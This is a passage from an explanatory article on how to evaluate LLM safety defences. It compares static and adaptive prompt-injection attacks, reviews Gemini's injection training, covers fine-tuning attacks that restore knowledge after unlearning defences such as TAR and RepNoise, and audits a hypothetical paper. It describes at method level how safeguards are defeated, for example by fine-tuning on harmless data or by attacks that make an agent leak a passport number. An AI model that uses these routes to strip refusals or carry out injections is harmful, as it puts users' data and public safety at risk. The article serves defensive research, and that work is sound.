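The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so it couldn't show whether any defence helped. The adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time without a defence and 47% with Spotlighting, although Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search would bring the rate back up. PIGuard lowered the adaptive attack's success rate on both models, but it also nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks Gemini completed.

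The gap between the last two columns reflects both adaptation and the many more tries the search had. A fairer comparison would give the static attack hundreds of different prompts per case. The MELON results better isolate the effect of knowing the defence. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search had a 76% success rate when the attacker didn't know about MELON and 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

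The team also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded in each one, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison overstates the advantage of any one person, since hundreds of people could try each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

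### Google's tests of Gemini

Static tests can also exaggerate a real improvement. Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on successful prompt injections, along with examples of how the model should have responded. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) first tested the model on 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5.

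They then developed new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself, aiming to make the model leak a passport number through an email or a calendar entry.

| Task | Attack method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
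| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

TAP and Actor Critic write their attacks in ordinary language, while Beam Search builds token strings that often look random. The training clearly helped, but much less than the drop from 92% to 18% suggests, although the two tests covered different tools and their figures aren't directly comparable. The calendar tool was not used in training, which may be why TAP still worked so well there. An evaluator who used only Beam Search would have run an adaptive test and still reported near-complete robustness.

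Adaptive attacks don't always do better than static ones. Shi and colleagues tried three attack methods on eight defences for Gemini 2.0. Attacks developed against the defended model did worse than attacks developed against the undefended one in 8 of the 24 combinations, and at least as well in the other 16. A perfect search would never do worse, because it could find the same prompts as the search on the undefended model. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defended models give the search poor feedback, much as obfuscated gradients do. They recommend running both kinds of test, and for a worst-case claim the evaluator should use the higher result.

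One simple defence held up fairly well. It adds a warning after the untrusted text, telling the model not to reveal private information. With this warning, the ASR of the adaptive TAP attack on the calendar task was 10.8% for Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% for Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues say the warning probably suits their simple test, in which the attacker needs only one extra action, and may work less well against more complex attacks. It could also stop the model from sharing information when the user wants it to.

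### A comparison from 2026

He et al. compared static and adaptive attacks on seven existing defences, recording the highest attack success rate (ASR) that each kind of attack achieved against each defence. On Qwen3-4B, these rates averaged 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between the two averages was 11.5 percentage points. The defences that looked best in the static test, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, had ASRs of up to 50% under adaptive attacks.

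These gaps are less certain than they look. The static attacks covered 420 cases but the adaptive ones only 40, because running them on every case would have taken too many resources. He and colleagues call these 40 a "vulnerable" subset. If they were easier to attack than the rest, some of the gap comes from the choice of cases. Reporting the static rate on the same 40 would show whether it does. With only 40 cases, the adaptive rates are also imprecise.

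He et al. also propose a defence, RETA, which trains the model to check its actions against the user's request. All six adaptive attacks they tried on it had attack success rates below 10%. RETA did better than the other defences, but the attacks on it came from the team that built it, as in most of the thirteen papers that Tramèr et al. re-examined.

### Testing how a defence is supposed to work

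A tester who doesn't know where to begin can start with the developers' explanation of why the defence works. If the explanation is right, certain attacks should fail, and the tester can try those first.

Qi and colleagues designed an attack to test the claim that RepNoise and TAR remove harmful information from a model. If a model has lost some knowledge, training it on unrelated material shouldn't bring that knowledge back. They fine-tuned the RepNoise model on two sets of 100 harmless examples. Across five runs and three benchmarks, this largely restored the model's willingness and ability to answer harmful questions. A hundred harmless examples can't teach a model how to help with many different crimes, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

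This result also matters for accidental damage, but a random hundred examples might do less damage than these two sets did. One set was designed to change the model's persona, and earlier researchers had selected the other from a larger dataset.

Qi and colleagues attacked TAR by fine-tuning the model on the retain set from TAR's training. This largely restored the model's accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions, whether they used the original team's code or their own.

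This kind of test works only if the training material is unrelated to the knowledge being tested. TAR's developers had found a lot of biology in the retain set for their first release, and a model could learn some answers from that text instead of recovering them. One way to check is to give the same training to a model that never had the knowledge, such as the ones O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data. If that model still scores about 25%, it isn't learning the answers from the training material.

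The same approach works for other explanations:

| How the defence is supposed to work | What should be true | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| It removes the knowledge | Unrelated training doesn't restore it | Fine-tune on harmless data |
| It keeps an attacker's training from succeeding | A stable training run also fails | Look for a jump in the loss and stabilise the run |
| A filter recognises harmful intent | Rewording doesn't help the attacker | Let the search see the filter's verdicts |
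| It relies on a hidden check | Knowing how the check works doesn't help | Give the attacker the paper and code |

If a defence fails such a test, the explanation is wrong, even if the defence still makes attacks harder. Passing the test rules out only one way the defence might fail.

### Defences against fine-tuning under other attacks

An attacker who has the weights doesn't have to fine-tune them. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried two well-known attacks that require no fine-tuning on TAR and on SEAM, a defence designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities. According to their summary, the attacks raised the ASR from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

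The two defences gave very different results on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) before and after the stronger of the two attacks.

| Benchmark | No added defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM gave almost no protection on two of the three benchmarks. TAR did better than the undefended model on all three, but its rate on HarmBench was already 29% before the attack, so the summary's "below 10%" doesn't apply there. TAR's HarmBench figures are also inconsistent. The main comparison gives 33% after the attack, while a separate test of the number of tries gives 77% for what appears to be the same attack.

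Kuo and colleagues counted a prompt as broken if any of up to 96 versions of the attack worked on it. For SEAM on BeaverTails, the best single version, chosen on separate prompts, broke 58% of prompts, compared with 73% for all 96 combined. They also trained the defended models themselves, using a form of TAR meant to preserve refusals, so their results provide little evidence about the unlearning model that TAR's developers released.

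TAR's developers claimed only that it resists fine-tuning, so these results don't refute their claim. But a company deciding whether to release a model's weights needs to know about every attack that takes few resources. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reaches a similar conclusion from tests of three other open-weight models, including one with the same type of defence as SEAM.

Kuo and colleagues also trained models to resist the stronger attack. On a small Gemma model, this lowered the attack's success rate from 93% to 49%. The training had simulated this attack, so the new defence needs to be tested against an attack adapted to it.

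### Comparing results from different attacks

If testers design a separate attack for each defence, their results don't show which defence is better. One defence may have a lower ASR only because its tester had less time or fewer ideas. Nasr and colleagues warn readers not to use ASR to compare the twelve defences they tested.

Language models make the problem worse. Researchers working on image classifiers shared a common limit on attacks, such as changing each pixel by no more than 8/255 of its range. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that no such limit makes sense for jailbreaks, because a model should never give a harmful answer, whatever the prompt. If the attacker can also change the weights, evaluators have even more attacks and settings to consider.

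Shared tools can help. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) combines 12 attacks and 13 judges in one package and records how many queries and how much computation each attack uses. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, call for public leaderboards and separate tests of each kind of harm. But developers can tune a defence to any fixed set of attacks or any fixed judge. Rando and colleagues note that a defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can get a near-perfect score without catching the harmful answers that the judge misses.

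Work on image models suggests that a standard set of attacks can miss serious weaknesses. AutoAttack, a widely used automated test, was run against four of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke. It only partly succeeded against two of the four, while attacks designed for those two defences broke them completely.

Evaluators can instead standardise the test conditions and let testers choose the attack, as the TL-15 rating for safes does. For a language model, the rules could specify the tester's access, knowledge of the defence, number of queries, computing budget and working hours. He and colleagues partly did this by running the same six search methods against every defence and letting each method adapt to the defence. Automated searches like that of Hossain and colleagues adapt the settings to each model but still choose from a fixed list of attacks.

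### The tester's skill

The tester's skill matters most when an attack fails, because the defence may be strong or the tester may have missed something.

Developers know their own defence best but have the least to gain from breaking it. Nasr and colleagues ask them to spend some time attacking it by hand, and to release the code with an easy way for others to attack it too. Schwinn and colleagues note that adaptive tests of language models take a lot of human effort, which limits how many defences outsiders can check.

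Automation may reduce the effort of adapting attacks to a defence. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no automated tool could replace attacks designed by hand. In *Claudini* (2026), however, AI agents devised attack methods that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, and the paper proposes such automated research as the minimum standard for testing defences.

Less experienced testers can also look for signs that an attack isn't working properly. Athalye and colleagues list several signs for image classifiers, including when an attacker with full access does worse than one without it, or when random guessing finds successful attacks that a careful search misses. In image research, testers could remove all limits on the attacker and check that the ASR reached 100%. Schwinn and colleagues explain that this check doesn't carry over to jailbreaks, because automated attacks often fail even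 on undefended models. The check is easier to apply to fine-tuning attacks, which should at least work on the same model without the defence.

### Deciding when to stop

Even a skilled adaptive tester can't prove that a defence is safe, because the result is only a lower bound on the worst case. That bound is usually higher and more useful than the one a static test gives.

A tester has to stop at some point, and can give reasons for stopping. After Tramèr and colleagues had reduced the detector defence's accuracy to 11%, they doubled the number of search steps and restarted from ten random points, which lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point. The defence was also simple, with no obvious way to mislead the search. They concluded that a much stronger attack was unlikely, but did not rule it out.

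Some defences against prompt injection make the model plan all its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so the text can't change the plan. Nasr and colleagues left these defences out because the researchers' attacks would have been certain to fail in most of the scenarios. However, these defences work only for tasks that the model can plan in advance, so they can't handle a request such as "do what this email asks", where the right action depends on the text.

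## Combining the results and stating the claim

An evaluator who runs several attacks with different settings and seeds ends up with a long list of scores, but most readers will see only one number, usually in the abstract or the main table. Depending on how the evaluator arrives at that number, it can hide a successful attack even when every score is correct.

### How TAR's average hid a failure

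In the original TAR paper, Tamirisa and colleagues reported the main biosecurity result as an average over 28 fine-tuning attacks ("adversaries"). The TAR model's mean accuracy on the WMDP questions after these attacks was 31.3%, compared with 57.7% for the rival method RMU and 70.5% for the undefended model.

Many of the 28 attacks were near-duplicates. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of them fine-tuned the model on the same dataset, with changes to settings such as the learning rate, optimizer and batch size. If attacks that differ only in learning rate count as one, 13 remain. Only two used LoRA, and both broke the defence.

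An invented example shows how little two successes affect such an average. Suppose 26 attacks leave accuracy at 25%, the level of guessing, and two raise it to 60%. The mean is

(26 × 25% + 2 × 60%) / 28 = 27.5%.

A reader would conclude that the defence works almost perfectly, although anyone who uses one of the two successful attacks gets most of the knowledge back. Without changing the model, the evaluator could lower the mean further, to 26.3%, by adding another 28 attacks that fail. The evaluator could also get 42.5% for the same model by averaging the full fine-tuning attacks and the LoRA attacks separately, then taking the mean of the two averages.

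TAR's published mean is also consistent with several failures. Three of the 28 attacks could have restored accuracy to the full 70.5% if the other 25 averaged 26.6%.

This mean estimates what an attacker would achieve by picking an attack from the list at random. Real attackers have no reason to do that, and the list wasn't a sample of the attacks they use. Tamirisa and colleagues chose many of the attacks early in the project and added others that they found broke earlier versions of TAR. This is a sensible way to improve a defence, but it means they had already worked on defending against some of the attacks in the average.

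Tamirisa and colleagues published a chart of every attack, where a careful reader can find the failures. By their count, TAR withstood 23 of 24 attacks for chemical security and 21 of 24 for cybersecurity. These counts have the same weakness as the mean, because they depend on how many versions of each attack the tester includes.

### What changed in the revised paper

Tamirisa and colleagues report a mean of 35.2% over 26 biosecurity attacks in their 2025 version. The new mean is for a retrained model, with each attack averaged over three seeds. Their threat model now uses 500 steps as an example of the attacker's limit, where the original used 1,000 to 5,000.

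The number of attacks probably fell by two because the attacks were shortened. Two of the original attacks ran for 5,000 steps and were otherwise identical to two that ran for 1,000. With every attack cut to 500 steps, the two attacks in each pair are the same and count as one.

The two means are therefore not comparable. RMU's mean also rose, from 57.7% to 64.9%, even though the attacks were shorter. The revised headline figure is averaged first over seeds and then over attacks, and each step can hide a successful attack.

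### Three ways to combine attacks

Suppose an evaluator tries three attacks on five prompts, with these results:

| Attack | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Harmful | Harmful | Refused | Refused | Refused | 40% |
| B | Refused | Harmful | Harmful | Refused | Refused | 40% |
| C | Refused | Refused | Refused | Harmful | Refused | 20% |

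The evaluator can report any of three figures:

| Figure | Result | Suitable threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over attacks | 33% | Accidental damage, if the list reflects what ordinary developers do |
| Strongest single attack | 40% | An attacker who has to choose one method for every request |
| Strongest attack for each prompt | 80% | An attacker who can try every method on every request and recognise a success |

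To write the last two as formulas, let s(a, x) be 1 if attack a gets a harmful answer to prompt x, and 0 otherwise. The strongest single attack has an ASR of

max over a of [mean over x of s(a, x)],

and taking the strongest attack for each prompt gives

mean over x of [max over a of s(a, x)].

The per-prompt figure can't be lower than the success rate of the strongest single attack, because it includes every prompt that attack breaks. Athalye and colleagues recommend the per-prompt figure for image classifiers. An attacker who wants a particular photograph misclassified doesn't care whether the same method works on others.

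The per-prompt figure also suits most jailbreaks, because an attacker can try another prompt in seconds. It can suit fine-tuning attacks too, because someone with several altered models can send each request to all of them. The result of the strongest single attack is the better measure for someone who can do only one training run, or who wants to release one altered model for others to use.

Judge errors build up in the per-prompt figure, as they do with repeated sampling. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers will flag at least one of 28 harmless answers to the same prompt 43% of the time. Athalye and colleagues didn't have this problem because they knew the correct label of each image.

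The per-prompt figure is useless for multiple-choice tests such as WMDP, because for almost every question, at least one of 28 models guessing at random would pick the correct answer. The right figure for these tests is the score of the strongest single attack, retested on new questions.

### Scoring the whole course of an attack

Scores taken only at the end of fine-tuning don't show how long a defence held. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, measure the model before the attack and after every 100 steps, up to 500. At each point t they calculate a tamper resistance score,

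TRS(t) = Safety(t) × Capability(t).

Safety is the share of WMDP biosecurity questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its mean accuracy on three general tests. Because the formula multiplies the two, a defence that ruins the model can't get a high score. The final score, the tamper resistance integral (TRI), is the area under the TRS curve. The published values lie between 0 and 1, so they must be averages over the run.

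Suppose two hypothetical models both have a capability of 0.6 throughout. Their safety is 0.75, which is chance level, until the attack succeeds, and 0.3 afterwards. If the attack succeeds at step 400 on one model and at step 50 on the other, their TRIs are about 0.40 and 0.21, although their scores at step 500 are identical.

The difference matters to someone who wants to know how much training an attack takes. But both models fail against an attacker who can run 500 steps, and the TRI averages this failure with the period before it. The individual measurements are more useful for a worst-case claim, because they show when the attack first succeeded and how capable the model was then. In the *TamperTest* runs, safety and capability sometimes recovered for a while after falling, so the model isn't always most dangerous at the final step. An attacker can save it at several points and keep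 the best version.

Dahlgren and Muhamed tested eleven models with four attacks:

| Model | TRI |
|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini (highest of the eleven) | 0.358 |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no added defence | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B with representation rerouting | 0.297 |
| Llama 3 8B with TAR (lowest of the eleven) | 0.145 |

(The paper's text gives TAR's score as 0.161.) Latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations during safety training, scores 0.005 better than the undefended model. But halving the batch size changed the undefended model's score by 0.022, and that model also belongs to a slightly newer generation, so the lead is not evidence that the defense works.

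The top score went to a model with no added defence against tampering. The formula counts any wrong answer about biology as safety, so a model that was always poor at biology can score well without resisting tampering.

TAR's average safety was 0.917, which means it answered only about 8% of the biosecurity questions correctly, whereas guessing would get 25%. TAR must often have failed to give a usable answer, as its average capability of 0.144 also suggests. Part of its safety score therefore comes from broken output, which multiplying by capability rightly penalises.

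*TamperTest* has several of the weaknesses that can make a defence look strong. All four attacks train all the weights at a single learning rate, and each benchmark has only 100 questions. At a batch size of 8, the 500 steps cover 4,000 examples, compared with 64,000 in most of the attacks that Qi and colleagues ran on TAR. Dahlgren and Muhamed found the ranking stable across the four attacks, but that doesn't show whether it would hold with LoRA or a higher learning rate.

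### Limiting the claim

A robustness claim about a language model can be limited to attackers with a stated level of access, set of methods and computing budget. The TL-15 rating for safes is limited in a similar way. It specifies the attacker's skill, tools and time, so a buyer can decide whether that is enough. Athalye and colleagues ask for claims specific enough to test, such as 90% accuracy against an attacker who has full access and may change each pixel by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

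A comparable claim about unlearning might read: "After full or LoRA fine-tuning for up to 500 steps at a batch size of 64, with learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.001, the highest accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions in 200 runs was 29%." Another team can test this if the developers release the model, the code and all the settings. The wording also makes clear that the claim doesn't cover longer attacks or attacks without training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that people who run a model on their own computers can manipulate its prompts or internal representations at much lower cost than retraining it.

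The limits have to be realistic as well as clear. Athalye and colleagues object to limits on computing power that only stop the attack early. They argue that an image classifier that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. The same objection applies to a language model defence that holds for 500 attack steps if the attacker can easily run 5,000.

Delaying an attacker protects a safe more than it protects a downloaded model. A guard may interrupt a burglar who needs more than 15 minutes, but nobody interrupts a person fine-tuning a model at home. That person can also share the altered weights, so others can use them without repeating the attack.

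Making an attack harder or more expensive can still help when few people have the necessary money or skill, or when a company hosts the model and limits fine-tuning. Beyond some point, more protection is unnecessary because, as Tamirisa and colleagues note, an attacker who can spend a large fraction of the original training cost could train a model without safeguards instead. A defence that forced attackers to spend that much would be very valuable even though they could still break it.

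Preventing accidents is a separate benefit, and developers should test it separately. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a TAR model on economics texts, as an ordinary user might. Accuracy rose from 59.7% to 64.7% on economics questions, but only from 28.1% to 30.1% on the biosecurity questions. They used a learning rate one-tenth of the lower of the two rates in most of their attacks, so the result supports a claim about fine-tuning at a low learning rate on an unrelated subject. They also warn that ordinary users whose data happens to include restricted material may end up with a poor model.

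### An audit of an invented paper

In a hypothetical paper, researchers claim that their defence removes harmful knowledge from an eight-billion-parameter model and "resists fine-tuning and jailbreaks". They fine-tuned the defended model once on harmful examples, for 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.00002, and it then refused all 50 test prompts. Before fine-tuning, they had also tried ten published jailbreaks on the same prompts, and the average attack success rate was 2%. They used greedy decoding throughout.

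| Choice | What the result supports | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| One learning rate | The attack failed at 0.00002 with this schedule | Try full fine-tuning and LoRA at several learning rates |
| One seed | At least one order of the training data doesn't break the defence | Repeat the most harmful setting with new seeds |
| Greedy decoding | The model's most probable answers were refusals | Sample ten answers per prompt |
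| 50 prompts | After this attack, the true ASR on similar prompts is probably below 7.1% | Use several hundred prompts |
| Static attacks | Ten known jailbreaks rarely worked | Design an attack for this defence |

The auditor should begin with checks that need no new experiments. The first is to ask for the result of every attack on every prompt. The 2% average represents 10 successes in 500 attempts, and if all ten came from the same jailbreak, that jailbreak has an ASR of 20%. The second is to look at the training loss, which will show whether the fine-tuning attack ran properly.

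For the paid reruns, suppose that a fine-tuning run costs $2 and that generating and judging 1,000 answers costs $1. A reasonable order is:

| Order | Rerun | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeat the paper's fine-tuning attack on the defended and undefended models, with ten sampled answers to each of 100 prompts | $6.00 |
| 2 | Try full fine-tuning and LoRA at three learning rates, with a long warmup, a new seed for each run and one sampled answer to each of 100 prompts | $12.60 |
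| 3 | Fine-tune once on harmless data and test on 100 prompts | $2.10 |
| 4 | Repeat the most harmful setting with four more seeds | $8.40 |
| 5 | Test the most harmful model on 340 new prompts with ten answers each, and check its general ability | $4.50 |
| 6 | Design a jailbreak for this defence | Mainly working time |

The first rerun includes the undefended model because an attack that fails even on that model provides no evidence about the defence. The rerun also tests whether greedy decoding hid harmful answers.

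The different settings come next because similar changes overturned the results for both RepNoise and TAR. Giving each run its own seed tests the settings and the seed together. If a run succeeds, the auditor won't know which change was responsible, but the claim is refuted either way. A budget of only $20 is best spent on these first two reruns.

Fine-tuning the model on harmless data tests the paper's explanation and takes little compute. If the model then answers harmful questions competently, the defence didn't remove the knowledge needed to answer them.

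Extra seeds are worth running once the auditor has found a promising setting. The larger set of prompts can wait until the end, since testing hundreds of prompts after a weak attack only measures that weak attack more precisely. An auditor who finds a clearly successful attack at any stage can go straight to confirming it on new prompts.

The tailored jailbreak comes last only because it takes the most working time. An auditor with a free week and little money should start it much earlier, since the claim about jailbreaks depends on it.

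If the defence survives the first five reruns, the auditor has spent about $34 and attacked the defended model with 12 fine-tuning runs. Suppose the most harmful of the resulting models refused all 340 new prompts in every sampled answer. The 95% upper limit on the share of similar prompts that would break that model in ten tries is then 1.1%, ignoring any errors by the judge. The paper could fairly claim resistance to 500 steps of fine-tuning over the range of settings tested. It should drop the words "and jailbreaks" until someone has tried to design a jailbreak for this defence.
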